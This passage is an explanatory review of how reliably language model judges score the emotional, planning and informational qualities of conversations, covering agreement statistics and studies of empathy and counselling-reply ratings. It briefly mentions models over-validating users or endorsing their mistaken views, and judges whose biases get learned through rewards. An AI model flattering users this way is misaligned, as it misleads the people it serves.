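# How reliably language models judge the emotional, planning and informational qualities of conversation

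## What language model judges do and how their reliability is measured

A language model judge is a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) prompted to score or compare pieces of text. Developers use judges where human raters would be too slow or too expensive, for instance to rank chatbots or to provide the training signal for other models. Much of the text is conversation, which is hard to grade because a reply can be good in different ways. It can comfort someone, show a grasp of what that person believes and wants, or pass on correct information, and a judge that scores one of these qualities accurately may not score another accurately. A figure for how often a judge agrees with people therefore means little unless the reader knows which quality the judge scored, which people it agreed with and which statistic the researchers computed.

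### From a conversation to a score

A person first decides what to evaluate and writes a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale the judge must apply. In the usual procedure described in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), users pick the cases and criteria, try out models and prompts, run the chosen set-up on all the cases, and report the scores, typically with a correlation against some reference. For each case, the prompt contains the rubric, the conversation and sometimes an ideal answer for comparison. The judge produces text, and a short script extracts the verdict from it. The text can also include an explanation and suggestions for improvement (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). Some prompts tell the judge to reason step by step before scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical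 studies and found that nearly all steered the judge through its prompt, most often with a rubric.

Judges usually either score a single reply or compare two. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt of each type. The scoring prompt lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the judge returns one whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Because the number combines all four criteria, a reader can't tell from a score of 70 which of them lowered it. The comparison prompt presents two replies to the same question, and the judge returns A, B or a tie and rates its confidence.

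A judge that compares two replies does not have to apply a scale consistently across thousands of conversations, but its verdict shows only which reply is better, and both may be poor. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) accordingly links comparison with collecting preferences, and single scores with uses that need an absolute level, such as grading. Comparison also lets the order in which the replies are shown affect the verdict, so careful users show each pair in both orders.

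A judge's score becomes a reward when a training program feeds it back to the model that wrote the reply. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the judge rates a reply on a scale such as 1 to 10 and the rating is the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the judge compares two replies instead, the program must first convert its answer into numbers. One method, which Chehbouni and colleagues describe in *LLJ Cards*, takes the judge's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the rescaled preference is 0.75 to 0.25.

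Developers can also collect many preferences, from people or from a judge, and train a separate model on them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) uses the term "reward model" only for this type, which learns to assign each reply a single number, higher for preferred replies than for rejected ones. Such a model's criteria come from its training data, so a user cannot rewrite them in a prompt, and it usually gives no explanation. In the wider sense, a reward model is any model whose scores are used to train another, so a prompted judge can be one too. A judge that overvalues warm phrasing will misplace some system in a ranking, but if its scores are used for training, the next system will learn to write warm phrases.

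### Emotional, planning and informational qualities

Suppose a woman writes to an airline's chat service at nine in the evening. Her father has died, and she has to fly home tomorrow instead of Friday. She believes her ticket can't be changed, so she is about to buy a second one. The reply reads: "I am so sorry about your father. Nobody should have to deal with an airline on a day like this. Take all the time you need, and call our office when you feel ready."

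The reply does well on emotional qualities, which concern how well a speaker recognises, acknowledges and responds to the other person's feelings. It does poorly on planning qualities, which concern how well a speaker chooses what to say to reach a goal, given what the other person believes, knows and wants. These draw on the ability to work out such things about someone else, which psychologists call theory of mind. The woman cannot take her time, and the reply does not correct the false belief that is about to cost her the price of a ticket. The reply also does poorly on informational qualities, which concern how well a speaker asks for, conveys and acts on the facts a task needs. Nobody asked for a booking number, named the fee for a change or mentioned that the office is shut until morning.

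This grouping is provisional, and published rubrics group these qualities differently. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) rated counselling replies on seven attributes. They put guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety under "cognitive support", and empathy, helpfulness and understanding under "affective resonance". They define understanding as how accurately a reply reflects the user's emotional experience and mental state, which fits both the emotional and planning groups used here. They define helpfulness as the capacity to reduce distress, whereas in the 0-to-100 prompt described earlier it means addressing the user's request. A judge could therefore rate the airline's reply as helpful under one rubric and useless under the other, and two studies that both report on "helpfulness" may be measuring different qualities.

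### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely scores agree across repeats, raters or judges, and validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error, which makes results differ from one application to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error reduces validity.

Repeating a measurement reveals only random errors, because a consistent bias recurs each time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot replies. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, agreed with itself almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but had the worst position bias of the 21. When every pair appears in both orders, the first-shown reply should win half the time, and this judge's share was 19 percentage points off. High repeatability is also easy to achieve. The study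 ran its judges at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Earlier experiments that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Biases other than position bias can also make a judge's scores consistent but invalid. A judge that scored empathy by counting the apologies in a reply would give the same score every time, as would one prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every separate score. Checking validity therefore requires evidence from outside the judge. Researchers most often correlate its scores with an accepted measure of the same quality, which gives evidence of convergent validity. They can also test whether the scores predict something that should depend on the quality (predictive validity), or whether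 they pick up other qualities as well (discriminant validity). A more direct check is to edit one quality of a conversation at a time and see whether the score changes when it should and only then. Chehbouni and colleagues stress in *LLJ Cards* that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores in a particular context, so evidence that a judge is valid for text summaries does not carry over to grief counselling.

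### Agreement on labels: Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters choose the same label, looks impressive whenever one label dominates, because two raters who mostly say "safe" will coincide often without trying. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

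For example, two raters might label 100 replies as "safe" or "unsafe". If both choose "safe" for 90 replies and each chooses "unsafe" for a different 5, they agree on 90% of the replies, so p_o is 0.90. Each rater says "safe" 95% of the time, so by chance both would say "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the replies and "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which makes p_e 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the 90 agreements had instead been 45 "safe" and 45 "unsafe", chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

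*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* treats this pattern of high agreement with low kappa as a paradox of the statistic. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. With 52 shared "yes" verdicts and one shared "no", kappa was 0.18. When the data were rearranged so that these counts were 27 and 26, agreement was still 88% but kappa was 0.77. A low kappa can therefore reflect a lopsided sample as much as poor raters. In the invented example, though, the negative kappa reflects a real disagreement, because the two raters never flagged the same reply. This matters a good deal if the purpose is to catch unsafe ones.

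Li and colleagues cite a study of educator dialogues and discharge summaries in which a judge reached 80% agreement with experts but a kappa of 0.59. Norman and colleagues found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot replies, and attributed the difference to chance. Chance cannot account for all of it, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the roughly 0.48 they report.

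Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike. This suits unordered labels, but on a five-point scale it ignores the fact that a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) defines the linear credit for scores i and j on an n-point scale as 1 − (|i − j| / (n − 1)); the quadratic version squares the fraction. On a five-point scale, a one-point miss earns 0.75 in the linear version and about 0.94 in the quadratic, while a four-point miss earns nothing in either. Quadratic weighting therefore tends to give a higher score to a judge that is often slightly off, so readers need to know which version a study used.

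Averaging over a whole rubric can obscure differences in a judge's reliability more than any choice of weights. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' kappa averaged 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to a perfect 1.00 on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the user to help.

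### Agreement on order and on level

For numerical scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks five replies as an expert does except for one swap of neighbours, Spearman's correlation is 0.90 and Kendall's tau is 0.80. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) favours tau where small disagreements carry high stakes, because tau is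 more sensitive to such local swaps.

None of these correlations registers whether the judge uses the scale as people do. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, warns that a judge with a constant offset in strictness can keep a high correlation while sitting far from the human scale. The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, can register the offset. It is a ratio of variances, the part of the variation that comes from real differences between the items divided by the total. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give two forms that matter here:

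ICC for consistency = V_items / (V_items + V_noise)

ICC for absolute agreement = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_noise)

V_raters is the variance between the raters' average scores, so a rater who always scores higher than the others increases the denominator of the second formula only.

Suppose experts give five replies 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 for empathy, and a judge scores each one 0.8 higher. Because the offset is constant, consistency and all three correlations are 1. The variance between items is 0.625 and the variance between the two raters' levels is 0.32, so absolute agreement is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.32), or 0.66. If the experts' scores had instead run from 3.8 to 4.2 in steps of 0.1, the same offset would have reduced absolute agreement to 0.07 while leaving consistency at 1.

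Consistency requires slightly more than the right order. A judge that compressed those first five scores into half their spread would keep a Pearson correlation of 1, but its consistency would fall to 0.80 because the differences between replies would no longer match. Badawi and colleagues, who apply both forms to judges of counselling replies, call values below 0.50 poor, up to 0.75 moderate, up to 0.90 good and higher values excellent. Liljequist and colleagues add that whether a value is good enough depends on what the measurement is for. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for picking out the highest and lowest items, but a fixed cut-off requires absolute agreement. The judge that scores everything 0.8 too high can therefore rank chatbots perfectly but will still pass replies that experts would fail at a pass mark of 3.5.

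AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the judge gives a number and the reference is a yes or no, such as whether a customer's problem was solved. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. If 4 conversations ended in a solution and 6 did not, there are 24 ways to pair a solved conversation with an unsolved one, and a judge that scores the solved conversation higher in 18 of those pairs has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it either.

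### Borrowed statistics that describe the test

Researchers who lack human labels sometimes use classical test theory, a body of statistics developed for exams that treats every score as a true score plus error. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how these statistics can appear to measure a judge while mostly measuring the material it judges. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers himself, so he knew the correct verdict on every point. The analysis covers the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts.

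The Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20, summarises how consistently the points of a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers. With K points it equals K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²), where p is the share of answers credited with a given point and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 when calculated from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 when calculated from the correct verdicts. It therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same. Zhu then ran simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. With only one judge and one prompt, KR-20 cannot separate the judge's errors from the variation between answers and between checklist points.

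The other two statistics look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, and error-free verdicts scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on it, depending on the mark. Livingston-Lewis accuracy treats the checklist as a sample from a longer list of possible points and estimates whether an answer that passes would still pass on another sample. The same error-free verdicts scored 0.75 to 0.85 on this measure. The judge's actual decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. Zhu's numbers come from one judge and from answers assembled from stock sentences, so they should not serve as estimates for other settings, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

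Zhu concludes that learning about the judge itself requires correct labels or deliberate variation in the wording of its instructions. Correct labels also show the direction of the judge's errors, which a correlation cannot. This judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.92, but it credited 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and rejected only 0.1% of those they contained.

### The choice of reference

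Zhu could create correct labels because a sentence about refrigerant is either in an answer or missing from it. Something similar is possible for many informational qualities. A label for empathy is somebody's opinion, so the measured quality of a judge depends on whose opinion is used. Li and colleagues report that the same judge agreed with at least one of several experts 83% of the time and with the majority of those experts 51% of the time. The first standard is looser because it counts a verdict as right if any expert shares it, which becomes easier to meet the more the experts differ.

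How much experts agree with one another also limits how closely a judge can be shown to match them. *BenGER* measures how reliable a single human reviewer is and treats that as part of the ceiling for any comparison between judge and human. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which correlations between judges and people were artificially high where the human raters were unsure, so a low ceiling doesn't always produce a low score. The raters' background matters too. *LLJ Cards* cites strong disagreement between annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity and annotators who were not, when both labelled the same material.

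The airline's reply shows how much references can differ on a single conversation. An expert in communication who rates acknowledgement of feelings would probably give it a high score. A crowd worker, an untrained rater paid by the item, might well do the same without noticing that the office is closed. The woman may have felt comforted at nine in the evening and cheated the next day, when she learned that her ticket had been changeable all along, so her rating depends on when someone asks for it. The booking record shows a second ticket and no change to the first. A judge that rated the reply highly would therefore agree with the expert but be wrong when measured against the booking record. The record is also an imperfect measure of the conversation, since a customer may buy or give up because of the price, whatever the airline's agent wrote.

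## Judging empathy against communication experts

There is no record of how empathic a reply was, as there is for a booking, so researchers usually test a judge of emotional qualities by comparing it with people who study supportive conversation. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how three such experts, a large group of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions about 200 conversations in which one side described a personal trouble and the other offered support. Northwestern University announced in *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that the models were "almost as good as human experts, and better than the average person" at identifying empathy. The evidence for this is strong on some of the questions and weak on others, and it changes again when judgments are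 compared with those of the person who received the support.

### Conversations, questions and raters

The conversations came in equal parts from four datasets, each with its own rubric:

- *Empathetic Dialogues* contains short chats between paid workers. Its three questions ask whether the replies showed an understanding of the other person's feelings, stayed on topic and were easy to understand.
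- EPITOME contains posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit. Raters decide whether a reply expresses warmth, explores the writer's experience and communicates an understanding of it.
- Perceived Empathy pairs an account of a difficult situation with one written reply. Six of its nine questions ask how the reply would make the discloser feel: understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen or cared for. The others concern emotional support, practical advice and effort.
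- Lend an Ear, which Kumar and colleagues designed themselves, contains four-minute conversations about trouble at work. Three questions cover desirable behaviour (validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding) and three cover undesirable behaviour (unsolicited advice, turning the focus on oneself, dismissing emotions).

The three experts also co-authored the study. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings. For the three older datasets, Kumar and colleagues used crowd ratings the datasets' creators had collected, and they hired crowd workers for Lend an Ear. The number of crowd workers per conversation ranged from one in EPITOME to as many as eleven in Lend an Ear.

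The judge had more guidance than the crowd workers, who received at most an hour of training. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication with seven worked examples. In one, a person says that they feel detached from everything, and the supporter asks whether they are going through depression. The guide explains that a yes-or-no question limits the answer and suggests asking what the detachment is like. The prompt also included three examples with the experts' scores. Part of the judge's advantage over the crowd workers may therefore come from better instructions and from examples of how these particular experts use the scale.

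### Overall agreement

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, with a range from 0.11 to 0.84. It was 0.60 between the experts and the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached at least 0.58 on 15 of the 21 questions.

The preprint gives two medians for agreement between the experts and the crowd, 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. Its figures for the 21 individual questions support 0.33, which is their median. The abstract of the journal version (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conclusion that models are more reliable than crowd workers but gives no kappa values.

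The judge's 0.60 does not mean that it outperformed the experts, because the 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares the judge with the median of all three, which partly cancels out individual quirks. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *What Users Cannot See*, and their data illustrate it. They compared two newer judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, with two clinically trained raters on replies to distressed Reddit users. The raters had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's own view of what caused the trouble or who was in the wrong. The judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the two raters.

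A supplementary table in the preprint gives lower medians for the same kind of prompt: 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. The caption doesn't make clear whether the table compares each model with the experts' median rating or takes the median of the model's agreement with each expert separately. If it compares the model with each expert separately, these figures are fairer to compare with the experts' 0.58, and Gemini falls slightly short of the experts.

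The experts could probably have agreed more closely too. They read a brief overview of each rubric before rating, whereas researchers in this field usually train raters together until they reach an acceptable level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues cite work with another rubric for comforting messages in which trained raters reached 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that also corrects for chance, compared with a median of 0.55 for the three experts. Kumar and colleagues therefore call their expert benchmark a conservative lower bound.

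### Agreement by type of question

The kappas vary widely between questions, which the medians don't show. The table lists the kappas for ten questions, with the median of the three expert pairs in the second column.

| Question | Between experts | Experts and judge | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
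| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Turning the focus on oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Expressing warmth (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Fluency (*Empathetic Dialogues*) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Relevance (*Empathetic Dialogues*) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
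| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Agreement is highest for qualities that a rater can identify in a specific sentence. For example, a supporter who encourages elaboration asks questions, and one who gives practical advice proposes something to do.

Whether a reply showed understanding is harder to judge, and the experts often disagreed. One expert might credit the airline's reply with understanding the bereaved woman's feelings, while another marks it down for misunderstanding her situation. The judge's 0.59 on both questions about understanding is well above the agreement between single experts, so it can approximate the middle of their opinions. But that middle is less informative about a reply when the opinions are far apart.

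The judge fails most clearly at identifying replies that dismiss emotions. The experts agreed with one another moderately well, so trained readers can judge this fairly consistently. Having few dismissive replies in the sample could lower kappa, but it would also have lowered the experts' agreement with each other on the same 50 conversations. The problem isn't limited to Gemini, as all three models have kappas between 0.11 and 0.14 in the supplementary table.

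One of the preprint's examples suggests that dismissal is hard to spot because it can be written without harsh words. A supporter writes, "Yea, we all wish things were different", and the experts call this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of the crowd workers who commented on it, one thought it validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged elaboration and another that it demonstrated understanding.

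This weakness affects later research. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people practise supporting a simulated partner and used a judge to score them on the six Lend an Ear behaviours. They cite the earlier study as evidence that models can annotate these behaviours reliably. The earlier study supports that claim for encouraging elaboration, on which they report that coaching raised scores by 0.59 standard deviations, but it gives little reason to trust the reported fall of 0.43 standard deviations in dismissing emotions.

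The low figure for relevance is less certain because the supplementary table lists Gemini at 0.45 on that question instead of 0.23. The higher value is close to the experts' agreement with one another.

Across the 21 questions, the judge tended to agree with the experts where they agreed with each other. The kappas for judge-expert agreement and agreement among experts had a correlation of 0.67, while the corresponding correlation for the crowd was 0.17. Matthew Groh, a co-author, concludes in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that judges are "only as reliable as the framework is". Dismissing emotions is an exception to this, because the judge rated it much less reliably than experts using the same rubric.

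### Expert agreement and F1 as benchmarks

Many studies of judges treat the experts' majority or median label as the truth and report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. For any one category it equals

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items that both the reference and the rater place in the category, FP those that only the rater places there, and FN those that only the reference places there. Kumar and colleagues argue that F1 is misleading for ratings on a scale, and they show this with the question of how accepted a reply would make the discloser feel.

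Raters answer that question on a scale from 1 to 7. To compute a binary F1, a researcher must choose a cut-off, for instance by counting 4 and above as "accepted". When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd, the binary F1 ranged from 45% to 94.7% depending on the cut-off, with an average of 68.4%. On the same ratings, F1 was 16.4% when all seven levels were kept separate.

Like raw agreement, F1 is high when a cut-off puts nearly everything on one side. If two raters agree that 45 of 50 replies are above the cut-off and disagree about the other five, F1 is 90/95, or 94.7%, even though they never agree that a reply is below it.

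F1 also penalises a near miss as heavily as a complete reversal, which makes long scales look worse than short ones. The experts' average F1 was 63.9% on EPITOME's three-point scale and 32.0% on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale. Their average weighted kappa, however, was lower on EPITOME (0.46) than on Perceived Empathy (0.60).

Agreement between experts provides a benchmark for each question. On fluency, a judge's kappa was 0.27 and the experts' was 0.28, which suggests that the low scores come from the question or the sample. On dismissing emotions, the experts reached 0.49, so the judge had room to do better. But agreement measures only reliability. Experts who share a theory of good support can agree closely and still be wrong about how a reply made somebody feel, and two of these three had trained together.

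### Overlap among the questions

Twenty-one questions need not measure 21 qualities. Kumar and colleagues checked for redundancy in the experts' ratings with variance inflation factors, which show how well the scores on one question can be predicted from the scores on the others in the same rubric. On the usual definition,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variance in one question's scores that the other questions account for. A value of 10 corresponds to an R² of 0.90. The factor exceeded 10 for all three questions in *Empathetic Dialogues* and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy.

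An expert's score for "validated" therefore adds little information to the scores for "understood", "affirmed" and "seen". The words may be near-synonyms, or replies that do one of these things may usually do the others. A halo effect could also produce this pattern, and the factors do not distinguish between these explanations. Agreement with experts on "validated", "affirmed" and "seen" does not establish that a judge can recognise three kinds of empathy. The overlap also affects the headline medians, because nine of the 21 kappas come from Perceived Empathy and largely measure the same judgement.

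People rating support they received themselves show a similar pattern. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 office workers to rate their own conversations with chatbots on seven dimensions of empathy. Ratings on the seven dimensions tended to rise and fall together, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. But of the individual chatbot turns that users rated on all seven, 8.4% were good on one dimension and poor on another.

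### Crowd workers' scores

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The judge's scores typically fell between those of the two groups, so it was also somewhat more lenient than the experts, as judges tend to be with counselling replies. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters reward good intentions, while experts look at what the supporter wrote.

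Such a difference in level lowers weighted kappa even when two raters order the conversations similarly. With quadratic weights, kappa can be written as

κ = 2C / (V₁ + V₂ + D²)

where C is the covariance of the two raters' scores, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, and D is the difference between their averages. The more generous one rater is, the larger D² becomes and the smaller the result. The crowd's 0.33 therefore mixes disagreement about which replies are better with disagreement about how high to score them.

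The follow-up study avoided differences in scoring level by asking 150 untrained observers to choose the more empathic of two conversations. When the judge's scores for the pair were one point apart, the observers picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than guessing. They picked it 73% of the time when the scores were five points apart, and 93% when they were ten points apart. A ranking based on all the observers' choices correlated at 0.75 with the judge's scores and at 0.85 with a ranking based on the judge's pairwise comparisons.

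These correlations are much higher than the earlier kappas would suggest, and removing generosity explains only part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues also pooled many choices and drew their conversations evenly from the worst to the best, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary people can recognise what experts value, at least when the difference between good and bad support is large.

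### The recipient's own experience

In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their troubles also rated how the reply made them feel. On the six questions about feelings, they agreed more with the crowd workers (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts (0.11).

The questions ask raters to predict how the discloser would feel, so the discloser's own answer is the closest thing to a correct one. The judge agreed with the experts at between 0.45 and 0.63 on these questions, but the experts' predictions were not far above chance, which complicates the headline result. Kumar and colleagues compared the experts' and crowd workers' answers with the disclosers' but did not do the same for the judge.

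Their explanation is that recipients and crowd workers both inflate their ratings to be polite, which makes the ratings artificially similar. Recipients did mostly use the top three points of the scale. But generosity alone cannot produce a kappa of 0.33, because if two groups gave high scores that were otherwise unrelated, C in the formula would be zero and so would kappa. The crowd workers must have picked up something about which replies recipients liked.

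Generosity could still explain the difference between the crowd's kappa and the experts'. Suppose both groups' scores correlate with the recipients' at 0.33 and every group's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the crowd's average equals the recipients', its kappa is 0.66/2, or 0.33. If the experts score two points lower on average, their kappa is 0.66/6, or 0.11. These match the reported values, so the experts may have ordered the replies just as well as the crowd did. Checking this would require each group's rank correlation with the recipients' ratings, since the two kappas alone can't settle it.

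On a rival reading, experts and recipients measure different things. Experts rate how well the supporter used recognised techniques, while recipients report an experience that also depends on their mood, expectations and history. Research on medical care gives this reading some support. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted the success of therapy better than therapists' or observers' ratings did. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same clinician's empathy correlated at only 0.12, and only the patients' ratings were associated with their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being. However, those clinicians were rating themselves, and generally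 content patients may report both more empathy and more satisfaction.

If part of the experience lies outside the text, a judge that reads only the text cannot recover all of it. In the lay ratings analysed in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variance, and differences between texts for only 19% to 22%. Suh and colleagues had a model predict how users rated the empathy they had received, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.369 with the users' ratings. One user took a routine disclaimer, which another reader might have skipped, as a sign that the chatbot was considering the request from several perspectives.

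The two measures also diverged in a trial of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions, one of which was told not to be empathetic, and scored 237 conversations using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the prompt from Kumar and colleagues. The judge detected this deliberate difference, giving the unempathetic version clearly lower scores on all three EPITOME questions. Many users did not notice it, and some thought the unempathetic version was the most empathetic of the three. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with how useful users found the advice, how capable they felt and whether they meant to follow it, with significant correlations between about 0.14 and 0.25. The researchers believe that empathy influenced people without their noticing, but this remains a conjecture because the main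 analysis included only 13 people.

The recipient's rating is still not the better measure for every purpose, since a reply can please someone by agreeing with a mistaken view. Chi and colleagues asked 94 untrained adults to read replies to other people's posts and look for endorsement of the poster's view. By majority vote, the readers found 18 of the 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had marked. They also rated friend-style replies as no less helpful than therapist-style replies, although the friend-style replies endorsed the poster's view more often. A recipient who wants to hear that the other person was to blame might find endorsement even harder to notice than these observers did.

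In the statement from Northwestern University, Groh similarly warns of over-validation by models, such as assuring someone that they did everything right. None of the 21 questions covers this, so a judge could match the experts on every question and still give an over-validating reply a high score.

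## Judging counselling replies on emotional and practical qualities

Kumar and colleagues mostly asked their raters about empathy, so their results provide little evidence on whether judges handle practical qualities better. Badawi and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MentalAlign-70k, having experts and judges score the same replies on both kinds of quality. They concluded that judges are reliable on guidance and information, less precise on empathy, and unreliable on safety. The conclusion about guidance and information holds when judges rank systems but is weaker when they score single replies. The conclusion about safety is largely due to the experts considering nearly all the systems safe.

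### The MentalAlign-70k benchmark

The benchmark contains 1,000 messages in which a person describes a mental health problem. Badawi and colleagues took them from three public counselling datasets, parts of which an AI had already reworded. Each message has ten alternative replies, the original from the dataset and nine from language models told to answer as a licensed psychiatrist. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing where each reply came from. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the same replies using the same rubric. This produced 70,000 scores from the experts and 70,000 from each model.

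Badawi and colleagues do not report how closely the experts agreed with one another. They say the experts spent five to ten minutes on each conversation and roughly 80 to 170 hours in total. Unless that total is per expert, it allows only one reading of each conversation. Five to ten minutes per conversation also leaves only four to nine seconds for each score, including the time to read ten replies, so the expert scores are probably noisy.

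The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four judges for each attribute. Absolute agreement, unlike the other form of the intraclass correlation, falls when a judge scores everything too high. The last column gives the experts' average scores for the lowest- and highest-rated of the nine models.

| Attribute | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' | Experts' averages for the nine models |
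|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 3.07 to 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 3.32 to 4.76 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 3.20 to 4.72 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 3.62 to 4.60 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 4.07 to 4.89 |
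| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 4.08 to 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 4.46 to 4.96 |

Consistency on empathy is almost as high as on guidance, so the judges could apparently tell which systems were more empathic. Consistency is much lower on relevance and safety, although the rubric groups both with guidance and informativeness. Consistency also depends on the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest consistency on safety (0.69), while o4-mini had the highest on guidance (0.95) and the lowest on safety (0.26).

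### Inflated empathy scores

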